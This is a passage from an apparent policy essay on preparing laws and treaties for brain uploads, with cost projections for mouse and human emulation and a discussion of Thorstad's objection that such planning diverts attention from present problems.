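| A mouse emulation learns a maze and remembers it the next day | A human upload may be months away if suitable scans exist | Adopt the finished drafts and bring inspections into force |
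| Running a mouse emulation costs 65 cents an hour | A human upload would cost about $800 an hour | Start passing laws on taxes and income support |

The last row allows for a law that takes ten years. If costs rise in proportion to the number of neurons, 65 cents for a mouse means about $800 for a person, and today's estimate of $40,000 an hour for a person means about $33 for a mouse. If costs also halve every two and a half years, the $800 will fall to $50 in ten years. A software breakthrough could bring several of these halvings at once, so legislators shouldn't count on having ten years.

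Some signs will be false alarms, like the "uploaded fly" of March 2026. Before doing anything expensive, such as closing laboratories, governments should ask people outside the project to test whether the upload can learn. They can start drafting a law before the results arrive, since little would be wasted if the alarm were false.

The first human upload would be the most obvious sign, and Miller thought it might come long before uploads were cheap. Rich people and firms would pay for it at a loss because whoever made it would be famous, and they could rent the computers instead of buying them. He estimated that $300 million might rent $3 billion of hardware for a thousand hours. At $40,000 an hour, a thousand hours would cost only $40 million.

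A slow, expensive upload would give legislators time to prepare, but it could also start the race that a treaty is supposed to prevent. Everyone would then expect cheap uploads eventually, and Miller suspected that governments would spend trillions of dollars to get them first. Talks about inspection should begin before that, perhaps when a fish or fly emulation first learns.

### Is all this a waste of attention?

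Planning for uploads takes time away from problems that people already have. Thorstad quotes a panel of AI researchers who complained of a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes" while neglecting nearer ones. He adds that belief in the singularity helped move charitable giving away from global health and development.

Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence will explode. He thinks windfall clauses, which oblige technology companies to share profits above a certain level, remain important but become less urgent if change is slower. He also warns that safety work done far in advance may be useless. For example, methods for making the logic-based AI programs of earlier decades safe might not help with today's neural networks. Later generations will also know more, have more money and, if all goes well, face fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty.

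He applies similar reasoning to people considering brain preservation in the hope of being uploaded. The longer they have to wait, the more likely the preservation is to fail or the company to go out of business. An optimist might even choose to undergo the procedure while still alive, although it would kill them.

Thorstad's argument is persuasive about detailed rules. Anyone who writes a tax schedule now for the uploads of 2050 will probably get it wrong, and in the example of the ten-year law, a poor fit was enough to make waiting better. But later generations can use their knowledge and money only if they have time. If they get two years' warning and need ten years to agree on a law, being richer may not help much. Uploads could also push down wages without the runaway growth in intelligence that Thorstad doubts.

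Several of the measures don't compete for attention in this way, because people have other reasons to adopt them. Diversified savings, secure computers and control over one's own brain data are useful even if no one builds an upload. Sandberg's proposal to treat virtual animals much like real ones requires little and already applies to experiments that laboratories are planning.

The objection is strongest against measures that have no other use, such as taxes on copies, voting rules for families of uploads, and inspection treaties. A small team could draft these in advance and leave the negotiation until the signs appear. Ten people at $200,000 a year each would cost $20 million over ten years, a tenth of the price of the whole law in the example. Suppose the draft has only a 10% chance of suiting the uploads that arrive, and that a suitable draft has only a 50% chance of passing within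 a two-year warning. The expected benefit would still be $50 million. The country would pay the other $180 million only if it saw the signs, which adds about $9 million to the expected cost of preparing for the two-year case, so the drafts are worth writing even on these pessimistic assumptions.
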